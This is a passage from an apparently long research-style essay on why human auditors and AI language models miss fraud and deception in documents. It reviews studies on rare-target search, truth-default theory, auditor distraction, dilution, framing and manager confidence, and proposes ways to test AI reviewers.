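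Any particular fraud scheme may also be much rarer than fraud as a whole. Players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If document reviewers behave similarly, a reviewer who sees inflated invoices every month could still often miss a forged bank confirmation.

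### Whether rarity changes the threshold or the skill

Most of the evidence suggests that rarity makes people more reluctant to report a target but does not reduce their ability to see one. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while d', which measures their ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. Professional searchers such as radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ detectably from novices. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, but the estimate of its size may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed to include them.

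The evidence from identity checks is more mixed. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, asked students to compare faces with ID cards when 20%, 50% or 80% of the cards belonged to someone else. When the two photographs were taken on the same day, only the criterion changed on the standard measures. When they were taken months or years apart and students received feedback on their answers, discriminability fell too. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found lower discriminability both when 10% of the IDs were fake and when 90% were. People seem to get worse at comparing faces when either matches or mismatches are rare, perhaps because they stop looking carefully for the rare kind of evidence.

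The 2021 study also tested whether seeing more fake IDs at work helps people catch them when they are rare. It recruited bouncers and bartenders, who probably see many borrowed IDs, and police officers, border officers and guards, who probably see few. Both groups missed rare fakes in much the same way as people who had never checked IDs for a living. The test is indirect because participants reported their own occupations and the researchers assumed how many fakes each group sees.

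Rarity mostly raises the threshold for flagging, so encouraging reviewers to flag more freely should help, but the threshold is hard to lower for long. *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching* (Papesh, Heisick and Warner, 2018) tested people on four blocks of 50 pairs of faces. By the second block, those who rarely saw a mismatch had become reluctant to report one. The researchers then tried three versions of a burst of frequent mismatches. Only one helped, slightly, and its effect had gone by the last block.

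### Practice without useful feedback

Feedback usually made the problem worse in these experiments, even though people who learn about their misses could correct them. Papesh and colleagues found that people responded to the rarity of mismatches only if they learned after each pair whether they had been right. In the visual search studies, too, feedback after every image went with a larger shift in the criterion.

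Caruso and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. When targets are rare, almost all feedback confirms that an ordinary item was ordinary, so people mainly learn that targets hardly ever occur. Feedback that exaggerates people's misses can instead make them flag more.

A document reviewer usually gets less feedback than a volunteer, and the feedback is more one-sided. Someone who reads 500 documents a year at a base rate of 1% will see about five frauds. A reviewer who catches half and never hears about the rest has two or three examples a year to learn from. Reviewers find out about their false alarms much more reliably, because someone investigates the documents they flag. In the example of 10,000 documents, 2,772 of the 2,842 investigations would show that the suspicion was wrong, while the 30 missed frauds would produce no feedback unless they came to light later.

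Caruso and colleagues note that when one kind of item becomes rare in a sorting task and people get no feedback, they sometimes widen their idea of what counts as that kind. A fraud reviewer who did this might start flagging clumsy but honest paperwork, so a lack of feedback doesn't necessarily make people more lenient. If reviewers who get little feedback still lean towards trust, their expectation of honesty probably comes from somewhere other than the documents they have reviewed.

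### Truth-default theory

Most people deal with honest statements all day, and the communication researcher Timothy Levine built truth-default theory on this. According to the theory, people normally take a message as true without considering whether it is honest, until a trigger makes them suspicious. The trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a claim they know to be false or a warning from a third party. They look for evidence of deceit only if the trigger is strong enough.

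Even when people look for lies, they are poor at detecting them from the message alone. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, the standard source, put average accuracy at just under 54% in experiments where guessing would give 50%. People also judge too many statements to be true.

That average depends on how many of the statements are lies. Park and Levine showed that overall accuracy is accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus accuracy on lies times the share of lies. If people believe 65% of true statements and disbelieve 43% of false ones, they score 54% when half of the statements are lies and about 65% when only 1% are. Somebody who believed everything would score 99% in the second case and miss every lie. Believing people is a good policy in everyday conversation, but overall accuracy is the wrong measure for someone whose job is to find the 1%.

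The theory explains how a competent document reviewer could accept a forgery without ever weighing the evidence for and against its authenticity. At Peregrine, the forged confirmations agreed with the forged statements, as honest records do, so the agreement gave the auditors no reason to suspect fraud.

### Street's alternative

The psychologist Chris Street rejects the idea that people believe by default. In his Adaptive Lie Detector theory (*ALIED*; Street, 2015), people look first for clues about the particular statement, such as a confession or an inconsistency. When those clues are weak, they fall back on what they know about the situation, for example that most people are honest or that salespeople exaggerate. On this view, a bias towards truth is an informed guess, and it should become a bias towards lies wherever people expect to be lied to. Police officers, who say they expect most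 people to lie to them, do show such a bias.

*Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts* (Street, Bischof and colleagues, 2015) tested this with invented interviews. The researchers told 80 participants that all the players of a trivia game had denied cheating, and that some were lying. Participants then learned, over 40 examples each, how closely four behaviours were linked to honesty. A higher-pitched voice, for instance, might accompany the truth 80% of the time for one participant and 50% for another. Next, the researchers told half of the participants that the game was so hard that most players must have cheated, and the rest that it was easy and most had been honest. Finally, everyone judged a new set of denials, each shown with one behaviour.

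When the behaviour went with truth exactly half of the time, and so was useless as a clue, participants believed 67% of the denials if they thought the game was easy and 41% if they thought it was hard. As the behaviours became better clues to either truth or lying, how hard participants thought the game was mattered less.

Bayes' rule would produce this pattern, because context matters less when the clue is strong. If the two groups start with 67% and 41% expectations of honesty, a clue that is four times as likely to accompany truth as a lie raises those expectations to 89% and 74%, which shrinks the gap from 26 points to 15.

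The experiment is good evidence that people can lean toward judging either "truth" or "lie", and that they lean most strongly when they have little other information. It is weaker evidence against truth-default theory, because the participants knew that some of the players were lying and had to give a verdict every time, so they were already suspicious. Levine's claim is about what happens before anyone raises the question of deception. Street replies that truth-default theory never gives a complete list of triggers for suspicion, so its defenders can call anything that leads to a judgment of "lie" a trigger after the fact, which makes the theory hard to test. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't settle how often readers consider deception when nobody has raised it.

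The two accounts may suit different reviewers. A border officer has to decide at every passport whether the face matches, which resembles Street's experiment. A peer reviewer whose journal asks only about methods and importance may never consider whether the data exist, which is closer to what Levine describes. Asking the peer reviewer directly whether anything suggests fabrication could prompt them to consider it. The officer is already checking for impostors and needs better clues, or a more accurate idea of how often impostors appear.

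People detect lies much better when they have strong clues. Street cites experiments in which people who knew the motive behind a statement judged it almost perfectly, and others in which background facts about a crime helped people detect lies about it. The near-chance average therefore describes people who have little evidence, and an auditor who can count the stock may do better.

### Truth bias in language models

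Language models have shown a bias towards truth as well. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to write arguments in German and English for given statements, and recorded what the writers believed. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe it, even if it was factually correct. This separated lying from being wrong, which many earlier tests had mixed together.

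The instruction-tuned language models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier, labelled most of the arguments truthful, and the larger models did too. When the prompt asked them to reason step by step before answering, they instead called too many arguments deceptive. They performed close to chance under either prompt.

The models may have performed at chance because the texts contain no usable clues. Velutharambath and colleagues checked the signs of lying that earlier research had proposed, such as vaguer wording or fewer references to oneself, and found practically no relation to whether the writer was lying. If a text contains no usable clue, d' will be near zero for any reader, and a prompt can change only the criterion. The step-by-step prompt led to fewer misses but more false alarms, without making the models better at detecting lies. For the same reason, the much stronger models of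 late 2026 may do no better on these texts, unless they find a signal that the earlier methods missed.

The models' explanations for their answers are more worrying for document review. They cited factual correctness and the expression of personal opinions as signs of honesty. Fraudulent accounts can contain a few invented balances among many correct facts, such as real suppliers, addresses and tax rates. A model that reasons this way could take the correct details as evidence that the accounts are honest.

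The models resemble people only partly. Both tended to judge texts truthful when there were few clues, as Street's account would predict for people. But the reversal under step-by-step prompting has no obvious parallel in the experiments on rare targets, where asking people to reconsider had little effect. The texts were short arguments by volunteers with nothing at stake, so they can't show how often a model would accept a forged invoice, which may contain clues that an argument lacks, such as totals that don't add up.

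### What could take the place of experience

People learn that fraud is rare by reading honest documents for years. An AI reviewer can only get its expectations from its training, its instructions or whatever else it sees during the review.

A model's training text contains far more descriptions of fraud than an auditor encounters in a career, but most of them were written by people who already knew about the fraud and explain where it was. The training text probably contains far fewer of the fraudulent documents as they looked to the reviewers who passed them, and undetected frauds appear in it as honest documents. A model could therefore describe fraud well and still treat the document it is reading as honest. Training can also have the opposite effect. A model trained to find errors in papers that always contain some could learn to always report something. This would fit GPT-5.5's long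 lists of comments in Litvak's test, although nobody has shown that it is the cause.

Instructions are the easiest of these to change, but in Zubeldia and colleagues' test they helped some models far more than others. Telling a model the true base rate could backfire. A model that reasoned correctly from "1% of these documents are fraudulent" would raise its threshold for flagging documents and miss more fraud, unless the operator also told it how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

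A safer arrangement is to ask the model to score the strength of the evidence of fraud and have the operator set the cut-off outside the model, using the base rate and the harm from each kind of error. The operator can then lower the cut-off after a wave of forgeries without rewriting the instructions. This only works if the scores separate fraudulent documents from sound ones. Even then, if 1% of documents were fraudulent, an AI reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% would flag mostly sound documents, and only about 7.5% of those it flagged would be fraudulent.

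The other documents in a session could also affect a model's verdicts. A model that works through a long batch in one session might learn from a run of honest documents that fraud is rare, and drift as Papesh's volunteers did within 100 pairs, especially if it also sees whether its earlier verdicts were right. This can't happen if the operator starts a fresh session for each document and keeps no memory between them. An experimenter could test for drift by placing the same forged document after 50 sound ones and after an even mix of sound and forged ones. However, a model that sees only one invoice per session can't notice that 30 different suppliers share a bank account.

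## Missing a warning sign or explaining it away

When a company lets many of its customers buy far more on credit than before, it should increase its allowance, the deduction it makes in its accounts for bad debts, because some of those customers will never pay. Leaving the allowance unchanged is a red flag, meaning a sign in a document or its context that fraud is more likely. This example comes from *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification*, Simon's 2008 dissertation on how auditors work out where a client might be cheating.

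An auditor might overlook the unchanged allowance, or notice it without realising that it should have risen. An auditor who does realise this might still blame a careless bookkeeper. A reminder to look out for fraud could help an auditor who overlooked the figure, but not one who doesn't know that the allowance should rise when customers become riskier.

### Failing to see what is in plain view

In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watched a video of a group passing a basketball and counted the passes. A person in a gorilla suit walked into the group, beat their chest and left. More than half of the viewers never saw the gorilla. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because your attention is on another task.

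In *The Invisible Fraud*, Edmonds, Sorensen and Stallings (2021) found that inattentional blindness also made senior audit associates, who are auditors a few years into their careers, worse at detecting visual signs of fraud. The signs in their experiment were in the evidence that auditors examine when they test a company's transactions and balances. The auditing standard's examples of suspicious signs, such as changes of font, are also visual. The result is easy to believe, because someone checking whether a stack of invoices agrees with the ledger is attending to the amounts, and a forged invoice can have the right amount on it.

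Edmonds and colleagues tried two remedies. One was priming, which here meant exposing people beforehand to something that brought fraud to mind. The other was strategic reasoning, or thinking about how the other side would act. Priming significantly reduced the blindness, and it is the remedy they recommend, because it is cheap and quick.

Priming could help auditors notice more or make them more willing to flag problems, and the false alarm rate would show which. The effect of a reminder may also wear off during a long audit, as the effect of a burst of frequent face mismatches did within a single session in Papesh and colleagues' study.

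### Steering the auditor elsewhere

Fraudsters have long taken advantage of auditors' limited attention. In the 1980s Sam Antar, then finance chief of the electronics retailer Crazy Eddie, had employees distract the auditors with small talk and invitations to lunch, according to the business magazine CFO. Barry Minkow of ZZZZ Best kept auditors' attention on the company's real carpet-cleaning business and away from its fake building-restoration unit.

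*Managing Audits to Manage Earnings* (Luippold, 2009) tested a subtler kind of distraction. In it, 76 auditors searched the financial statements of a fictional cardboard box maker for errors. Every auditor's copy understated staff pay by about $450,000, more than four times the materiality threshold, which let the company meet the profit forecast.

Some auditors also read a remark from management that a newcomer with little accounting experience had taken over the company's long-term asset records. The remark was a diversion, because the understated pay was elsewhere. About half of the auditors received asset accounts with two easy errors that cancelled each other out, and the rest received asset accounts with no errors.

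| What management did | Found the understated pay, all auditors | Found it, auditors with fewer than five wrong suspicions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 of 19 (32%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Planted easy errors | 6 of 19 (32%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Pointed to clean accounts | 5 of 21 (24%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Pointed to accounts with easy errors | 8 of 17 (47%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Luippold concludes that management can distract auditors by pointing them to clean accounts, but that pointing them to accounts with errors backfires. Auditors who find no errors where management admitted a weakness may conclude that if the riskiest accounts are in order, the rest probably are too. When they do find errors there, they seem to become suspicious of everything else.

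The gap between 7% and 44% depends on which auditors are counted. Luippold left out those with five or more wrong suspicions, because anyone who lists enough accounts will eventually include the right one. In the group that management pointed to clean accounts, this removed six auditors, four of whom had found the understated pay. With everyone included, the rates are 24% and 47%, a difference that could be due to chance.

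Luippold's main measure includes every auditor but reduces the credit for each wrong suspicion. An auditor who found the understated pay and nothing else scored 1, one who also listed three innocent accounts scored 0.25, and one who missed it scored 0. Auditors directed to clean accounts averaged 0.04 and those directed to accounts with errors averaged 0.27, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, auditors whom management didn't direct to any accounts averaged only 0.19, which is not reliably different from 0.04. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a diversion works better when it leads to clean accounts than to accounts with errors, but only weak evidence that auditors diverted to clean accounts do worse than auditors who aren't diverted at all.

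### Diluting a telling fact

Irrelevant information can lead readers to give a red flag less weight even when they have noticed it, which psychologists call the dilution effect. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen et al., 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which auditors judged the risk of fraudulent reporting. Their judgments were less extreme when evidence that helps tell fraud from honesty was mixed with evidence that does not.

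Irrelevant facts should not change the estimated probability of fraud. If the odds of fraud are 1 to 19 and a red flag is four times as likely to appear in a fraudulent company as in a sound one, seeing the flag raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. The head office is equally likely to have a given number of people in either kind of company, so learning that number multiplies the odds by one and leaves the probability at 17%.

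Dilution can occur when a reader averages the strength of the evidence instead of multiplying it. A reader who averages one fact of strength four with two irrelevant facts of strength one gets two instead of four, and so puts the probability of fraud at only 10%. The deceiver doesn't have to add the irrelevant facts, since an ordinary annual report already contains hundreds of them. Dilution should also weaken strong evidence of honesty, so it doesn't always favour the deceiver. But it does when a reader who started out expecting honesty has found one telling sign of fraud, because it leaves the reader more trusting than the evidence warrants.

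One remedy, named in the title of Eilifsen et al.'s paper, is to have auditors answer in frequencies, such as how many of 100 similar companies would be fraudulent. Another is to judge each sign separately before reading the rest of the file.

### Chance, mistake or fraud

A reviewer who notices the unchanged allowance still has to know what it should have been. In an invented example, customers of the company with the generous credit limits owed it $40 million last year, and the allowance was $0.8 million, or 2%. This year they owe $50 million and the allowance is still $0.8 million.

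- An auditor who compares the allowance with last year's sees no change, and therefore no problem.
- An auditor who expects 2% of whatever customers owe calculates $1 million and finds a gap of $0.2 million.
- An auditor who asks who owes the extra $10 million learns that they are weaker customers, about 6% of whose debts will go unpaid. The allowance should be $1.4 million, so the gap is $0.6 million.

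All three auditors have seen the same number, but only two have found an inconsistency and only one knows how large it is. In practice, auditors often don't work out what to expect. Luippold read 19 of the US audit regulator's inspection reports on large audit firms, from 2004 to 2007. Thirteen of them criticised this kind of analysis, and one fault they cited was the failure to set explicit expectations.

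The auditor who has found the $0.6 million gap can explain it in several ways. The new customers may be paying unusually well, in which case the allowance is right. Someone may have copied last year's figure by mistake. Or management may have kept the allowance low on purpose. *Evaluating the Intentionality of Identified Misstatements* notes that auditors who identify a misstatement should consider whether it might have been intentional, since intent is what makes it fraud.

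The company's goals help separate these explanations. If analysts forecast a profit of $10 million, the company reported $10.1 million, and a correct allowance would have cut that to $9.5 million and ended a run of meeting forecasts, management had a reason to keep the allowance low. This doesn't prove that it did so deliberately, but it suggests what to check next. Payments received since the year end would show whether the new customers are paying. If managers were trying to reach the forecast, other figures that depend on their judgment are probably also skewed to raise profit.

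Honest errors should raise profit about as often as they lower it, while a manager trying to reach a profit target will make only errors that raise it. An error is therefore twice as likely to raise profit under fraud as under honest carelessness. If the auditor starts with a 5% probability of fraud, one error that raises profit increases it to about 10%, three to 30% and five to 63%. This calculation assumes the errors are independent. An honest but optimistic manager who made all five estimates could produce the same pattern.

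An auditor who treats each discrepancy separately will miss the pattern they form, because each has a good innocent explanation. The client may also supply that explanation, and if it is polished, the auditor can end the inquiry too early.

### Why a few audit partners caught the frauds

Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001), in *Detecting Deception*, built a theory of fraud detection around this use of goals. They asked 24 partners in international accounting firms to review four cases about real companies. All four companies had committed financial fraud, but the partners didn't know that. Many partners missed the manipulations, but a few consistently detected them.

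The successful partners can't have learned much from previous frauds, because auditors rarely see one. Only about 9% of Simon's less experienced auditors had encountered a material fraud in the previous three years. Johnson and colleagues argue that the partners used skills from everyday life, where everyone has dealt with people who mislead others to get what they want. When something in a friend's story doesn't fit, people ask what the friend might want them to believe.

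The theory is a variation on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. To take this stance towards something is to predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. A person playing chess against a computer can ask which move would help it win without knowing how the program works. In an audit, the approach has three steps, which Simon sets out:

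1. Work out what the company's figures should be.
2. Look for inconsistencies between those expectations and the reported figures.
3. Ask which inconsistencies would help management to achieve its goals.

This explains the successes, but every partner has presumably dealt with liars, so Johnson and colleagues needed a different explanation for the failures. They attribute the failures to "bugs", or faults in the partners' knowledge of accounting. An auditor may understand that managers want to reach a profit forecast and still think that an allowance only needs to match last year's. That auditor finds no inconsistency to interpret in light of management's goals.

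Johnson and colleagues tested the theory with a computer model that used the proposed rules of thumb. The model detected the frauds in the partners' cases. They then gave the model faults based on each partner's errors. The faulty versions accounted for 84 of the 96 results (24 partners with four cases each), or 88%.

The 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because the faults were inferred from the same errors that the model then had to reproduce. A harder test would have inferred each partner's faults from two cases and used them to predict the results of the other two. The figure also needs a baseline. If 65 of the 96 results were misses, for example, a model that always predicted a miss would get those 65 right.

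Some consistent success could also be luck. If each partner had a 50% chance of catching each fraud, about one in 16 would catch all four, which is one or two of the 24 partners. If the chance was 30%, probably none would. The theory could still be right about how the successful partners reasoned, but four cases are too few to establish who is reliably good at catching fraud.

Every case was a fraud, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms, and a partner or model that distrusted every company would have got a perfect score. Testing for this would have required some sound companies as well. *Where did they go wrong?* (Grazioli, 2004) describes a later experiment on internet fraud that included a legitimate site as a control. Eighty MBA students visited either a real shopping site or a copy of it with six deceptive changes.

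### Reasoning on both sides

More recent experiments support the idea that people use goals to detect lies. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, used a game in which one player sees the true state of affairs and reports it to another, who either accepts the report or calls it a lie. A bigger lie earns the first player more if it succeeds, but it is also less plausible. The second player wants to catch lies but also to avoid false accusations. In the model, the value of calling report r a lie is proportional to:

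sum over every possible truth k of: [payoff for accusing if k is true] × [chance that the sender would report r if k is true] × [chance of k]

The last term describes the world, such as how often companies of this size have very few bad debts. Estimating the middle term requires the intentional stance, which means asking what this sender, with these goals, would report in each situation. An auditor who leaves out the middle term can judge how unusual a figure is but not how useful it would be to a liar.

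Oey and colleagues found that players adjusted their accusations of lying according to what the other player stood to gain and how common each true value was. Liars also adapted their lies to what they thought the other player believed, even when they knew those beliefs were wrong. A fraudster who understands auditors' expectations can likewise choose figures that match them, leaving no inconsistency to find.

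### The deceivers' tactics

Grazioli, Johnson and their collaborators also classified the ways deceivers mislead people. Ramamoorti (2008), in *The Psychology and Sociology of Fraud*, credits them with identifying six tactics used in false financial statements: masking, dazzling, decoying, repackaging, mimicking and double play. *Types of Online Deception* lists the same tactics for online fraud, except that it has relabelling instead of repackaging and adds inventing. The examples below are from UVA Magazine's *Cyber Safe* (2007), for which Grazioli was interviewed.

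| Tactic | How it misleads | Example from online fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Conceals a fact that matters | A newsletter doesn't disclose that it takes money from companies whose shares it recommends |
| Dazzling | Obscures a fact so that readers can't make it out | A "free trial" doesn't make clear that users must cancel or pay |
| Decoying | Draws attention away from what matters | An offer of free shares is really a way to collect personal details |
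| Repackaging or relabelling | Presents something real as better than it is | A seller describes a very risky investment as sound |
| Mimicking | Makes something false look genuine | A website copies a bank's |
| Inventing | Makes up something that doesn't exist | A seller auctions goods they don't have |
| Double play | Lets readers believe they have found a secret | A false tip arrives in what looks like a misdirected internal memo |

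The tactics interfere with different parts of a review. Decoying, as in Luippold's experiment, affects what the auditor looks at, and dazzling can hide a figure among others. Repackaging leaves the item visible but gives it an innocent meaning. Many frauds combine tactics. Minkow, for example, invented a business and then kept auditors busy with a real one.

Good mimicry is especially hard to detect with the intentional stance, because the method starts from an inconsistency and Peregrine's forged records agreed with each other. The auditors would have had to start from a possible goal instead, ask how Wasendorf could fake a bank balance, and then check whether the address they had for the bank was really the bank's.

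### Asking auditors about managers' goals

Simon's experiment was the first to test whether prompting auditors to think about managers' goals would help them find fraud. Simon gave 85 auditors, who averaged less than three years' experience, a case based on a real fraud. All of them received the same red flags and financial ratios. The prompted auditors also noted which ratios differed from what they expected, listed up to three goals that could lead management to commit fraud, and matched the red flags and ratios to each goal. Then everyone listed the specific ways the company might be committing fraud.

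| | Prompted | Not prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicions that matched the real fraud | 2.26 | 1.61 |
| All suspicions | 4.05 | 3.91 |
| Share that matched the real fraud | 52% | 40% |
| Minutes spent on the case | 46 | 36 |

The prompted auditors listed about as many suspicions as the others, but more of their suspicions were right. This is better evidence that the prompt helped than a higher count alone, which auditors could reach by suspecting more things. However, part of the benefit may come from the prompted auditors' extra ten minutes, because the unprompted auditors had no task to fill that time.

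Auditors who identified more of the relevant risks also proposed more audit procedures that would have targeted the fraud. Their overall rating of the fraud risk, from 0 to 100, did not predict how many of these procedures they proposed. An auditor can feel sure that something is wrong with a company without knowing which account to test.

Simon also asked some auditors to write down what they expected the year's ratios to be before seeing them. Although this should have made inconsistencies easier to spot, prompted auditors who did it noted about as many surprising ratios as those who didn't, and identified no more of the relevant risks. Auditing standards already call for auditors to form expectations, so the others may have done so in their heads.

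Like Johnson's partners, Simon's auditors saw a fraudulent company but no honest one. Auditors can name goals that could lead managers to commit fraud at almost any business, because nearly every management wants higher profits. Asking for such goals might therefore produce equally convincing suspicions about honest companies. The experiment also measured auditors' ideas about where fraud might be, not whether they would have found it.

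Other prompts ask auditors to consider what managers expect auditors to do. Auditors spend most of their time on accounts they consider risky, so a manager who knows this can misstate the others. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* tested such prompts in an audit game with several accounts. Without a prompt, auditors concentrated on the "high-risk" accounts. With one, they used more resources and put almost all of the increase into the "low-risk" accounts.

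The prompt changed where auditors looked, but it made the audit more expensive. Extra work on low-risk accounts is worthwhile only if managers hide fraud there often enough. The same way of thinking could help against a diversion like Luippold's. An auditor who asks why management volunteered a weakness might treat the remark as evidence about management as well as a guide to the asset accounts.

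### Red-flag checklists

Checklists are a simpler way to remind auditors to consider warning signs, but they may not improve fraud detection. In 1989 the accounting researcher Karen Pincus compared auditors who used a red-flag questionnaire with auditors who didn't, on one case with fraud and one without. The questionnaire led auditors to consider a wider and more uniform set of signs. It didn't significantly change their assessment of the sound company, and the auditors who used it did worse at assessing the fraudulent one.

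Dilution could explain this disappointing result. A long questionnaire about a fraudulent company will produce a few alarming answers among many reassuring or irrelevant ones, and auditors who average them all will be less worried than auditors who see only the alarming ones.

Red flags are also very general. Simon gives the example of managers whose pay depends on reaching profit targets. Such pay is a reason to suspect fraud, but it doesn't show which accounts the managers would falsify, and many honest managers are paid the same way. All of Simon's auditors had a list of red flags, and those who connected it to goals used it better.

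The checklist in Chauvin and colleagues' study of peer review worked much better, at least for finding missing information. Each item named something specific that a clinical trial report should contain, so the reader could check for it in the manuscript. A fraud checklist might improve in the same way if reviewers used it to check whether the allowance for loan losses had kept pace with riskier lending, rather than to judge whether management seemed aggressive.

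### Distraction and motives in AI reviewers

A language model can process every line of a document and still give the decisive line no weight in its verdict. This resembles inattentional blindness, though the cause is different. To tell whether the model lacked the information or failed to use it, a researcher can ask about the line directly in a separate session. For example, if the model correctly explains why an allowance looks too low but doesn't mention it when reviewing the whole report, it had the information but failed to use it in the wider task.

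In Zubeldia and colleagues' 2026 test, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved greatly when given detailed instructions, which fits this description. The instructions may have worked on Gemini much as priming worked on the audit associates, but the test used planted errors rather than signs of deception.

Besides diluting the suspicious facts, each true but irrelevant fact could make a model more trusting if the model treats correct details as a sign of honesty, as those in Velutharambath and colleagues' 2025 study did.

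That study didn't add irrelevant material to the same document to see whether the verdict changed, so it can't show how easily a model is distracted. Researchers could test this with Luippold's design by giving a model the same accounts with and without management's remark about the inexperienced newcomer. They could also include accounts in which staff pay was correct, to check whether the remark had merely made the model more lenient.

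Some evidence suggests that information about motives can help software detect lies. *Should I Trust You?* studies Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray one another. Its system translates a proposed deal into a logical form and calculates how much each side would gain from it, using estimates of how good each position is. Combining these gains with features of the text can make the system better at detecting deception. An offer that is too good to be true may be worded in a friendly way but look suspicious once the system has calculated who benefits.

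This is close to Johnson and colleagues' idea, but Diplomacy has fixed rules and a clear definition of winning. An AI reviewer of company accounts would have to infer the managers' goals from things like profit forecasts, bonus schemes and loan conditions. An agentic judge could look up these sources and calculate how much each doubtful estimate adds to profit. That would be a stronger version of the method than telling a model to think about motives.

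Simply telling a model to consider motives could easily make it more suspicious without making it more accurate, as step-by-step prompting did in Velutharambath and colleagues' study. A motive prompt may work better on company accounts, which often contain more clues than the short arguments in that study. It would still need testing on the accounts of honest companies, because a model can invent a motive for cheating as easily as an auditor can.

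## Trusting a fluent and plausible account

In an invented example, a company's customers owe it $20 million, up from $12 million a year ago. Management explains that sales have grown, and the accounts do show a rise from $100 million to $125 million. Growing companies usually have more unpaid invoices, so the explanation is plausible and an auditor could easily accept it. But if customers were paying as promptly as before, 25% more sales would have raised the amount they owe to only $15 million. Instead, it has risen from about 44 days' worth of sales to 58. Either customers have become slower to pay or some of the sales never happened.

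An auditor who accepts sales growth as the reason receivables rose has checked only that the explanation is consistent. The auditor can calculate days sales outstanding to see how much of the rise growth can explain, and write to the customers to find out whether they really owe the money. Consistency alone is a poor check for deception because a deceiver can make the parts of an account agree, as Russell Wasendorf did at Peregrine Financial Group.

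### Framing a company's accounts

The boom in this example is a frame, a description of a company that influences how readers interpret its figures. In *Effects of framing on auditor decisions* (1991), Johnson, Jamal and Berryman studied three expert and three novice auditors who thought aloud while reviewing two real cases in which the original auditors had missed the problem.

In one case, managers had manipulated the company's income, and all six auditors at first thought the company was growing. Two of them, an expert and a novice, then saw a pattern in the signs, concluded that the company was in decline and found the fraud. The other four missed it. Only the two who found it had experience in the company's industry.

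The other case was an error that greatly overstated what customers owed. None of the six knew that industry. The experts still found the error because they asked whether the company could collect the money. The novices, who thought of the debts as collateral, missed it. General experience was enough to find the error but not the fraud. With six people and one case of each kind, this is only a hint, but it makes sense, because an auditor who knows what a declining company in the industry looks like can compare management's account with another explanation.

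Having another story may not be enough, though. Jamal, Johnson and Berryman (1995), in *Detecting Framing Effects in Financial Statements*, gave 24 audit partners four cases in which management had committed fraud and covered it with a misleading description of the company. The partners used two methods:

- Some considered several alternative interpretations of the figures. They saw through management's description in all four cases and missed the fraud in all four.
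- Others converted the figures into a standard form and then added up the doubtful items, as auditing standards required. They saw through the description and found the fraud in all four cases.

Adding up distortions matters because a fraud can consist of many small ones. Suppose an error of $0.5 million would be material, and four estimates each overstate profit by $0.2 million. An auditor who takes them one at a time can dismiss each as immaterial, although together they overstate profit by $0.8 million. Even an auditor who already doubts that the company is growing may conclude this way that the accounts contain nothing serious.

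The partners chose their own methods, so the ones who added up the items may have been better auditors. The experiment, like the 2001 study led by Johnson, included no honest companies, so it can't measure false alarms. Both studies had 24 partners and four fraud cases, so the two articles probably describe the same reviews and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### Confident managers

Managers can make an explanation more convincing just by sounding sure of it. *Pulling the wool over the auditors' eyes* (Amble, 2015) describes an experiment by the accounting professor Jennifer Joe and colleagues, in which 67 senior auditors audited a fictional company whose managers said either "I am absolutely certain" or "I suppose". The managers' confidence made no difference when the company was low-risk, but when it was high-risk, auditors relied more on the confident managers, planned fewer tests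 and chose less reliable ones.

Auditors should do the opposite, because they most need independent evidence at risky companies. In *Expressed Confidence and Skepticism*, a dissertation on the same question, Aghazadeh (2012) found that auditors relied on confidence at a client with weak controls and ignored it at a client with strong controls. Aghazadeh had considered the possibility that auditors would treat confidence as a sign of deception at the client with weak controls. The dissertation and *Auditors' response to management confidence and misstatement risk* (Aghazadeh and Joe, 2022) may describe the same experiment, since they share an author.

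Researchers have suggested several reasons why a manager's confidence sways auditors. Aghazadeh proposes that weak controls leave auditors uncertain, and a confident answer relieves the uncertainty. Aghazadeh also suggests that the warning signs at a risky client take so much effort to process that auditors fall back on a simple rule. Joe prefers ironic process theory, which holds that trying to ignore something keeps it in mind. If Joe is right, telling auditors to disregard a manager's confidence could strengthen its effect. If mental effort is the cause, giving auditors the manager's explanation in writing and more time to consider it should help.

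Auditors don't always defer to confidence. In Aghazadeh's task about restaurant reviews, confidence had no effect on their judgments. But they do seem to rely heavily on who is making a claim. In a 1999 experiment by Haynes, which Aghazadeh reviews, auditors gave more weight to signs that a client was reliable than to what the evidence showed.

Under auditing standards, managers' answers to auditors' questions are not sufficient evidence by themselves. But even experienced auditors often accept those answers without further support, according to inspections and experiments cited in Journal of Accountancy's *Biases jeopardize audit quality* (2019).

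Some answers are also easier to check than others. *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements* (Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle, 2024) distinguishes excuses, which make a manager's behaviour seem unintentional, from justifications, which make it seem appropriate. A manager asked about the unchanged allowance for bad debts could offer the excuse that a clerk made a copying mistake, or the justification that new customers pay unusually well. A reviewer can check the justification against later payments, but the excuse is about intent, and the accounts may contain nothing that could contradict it.

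### Welcome results in peer review

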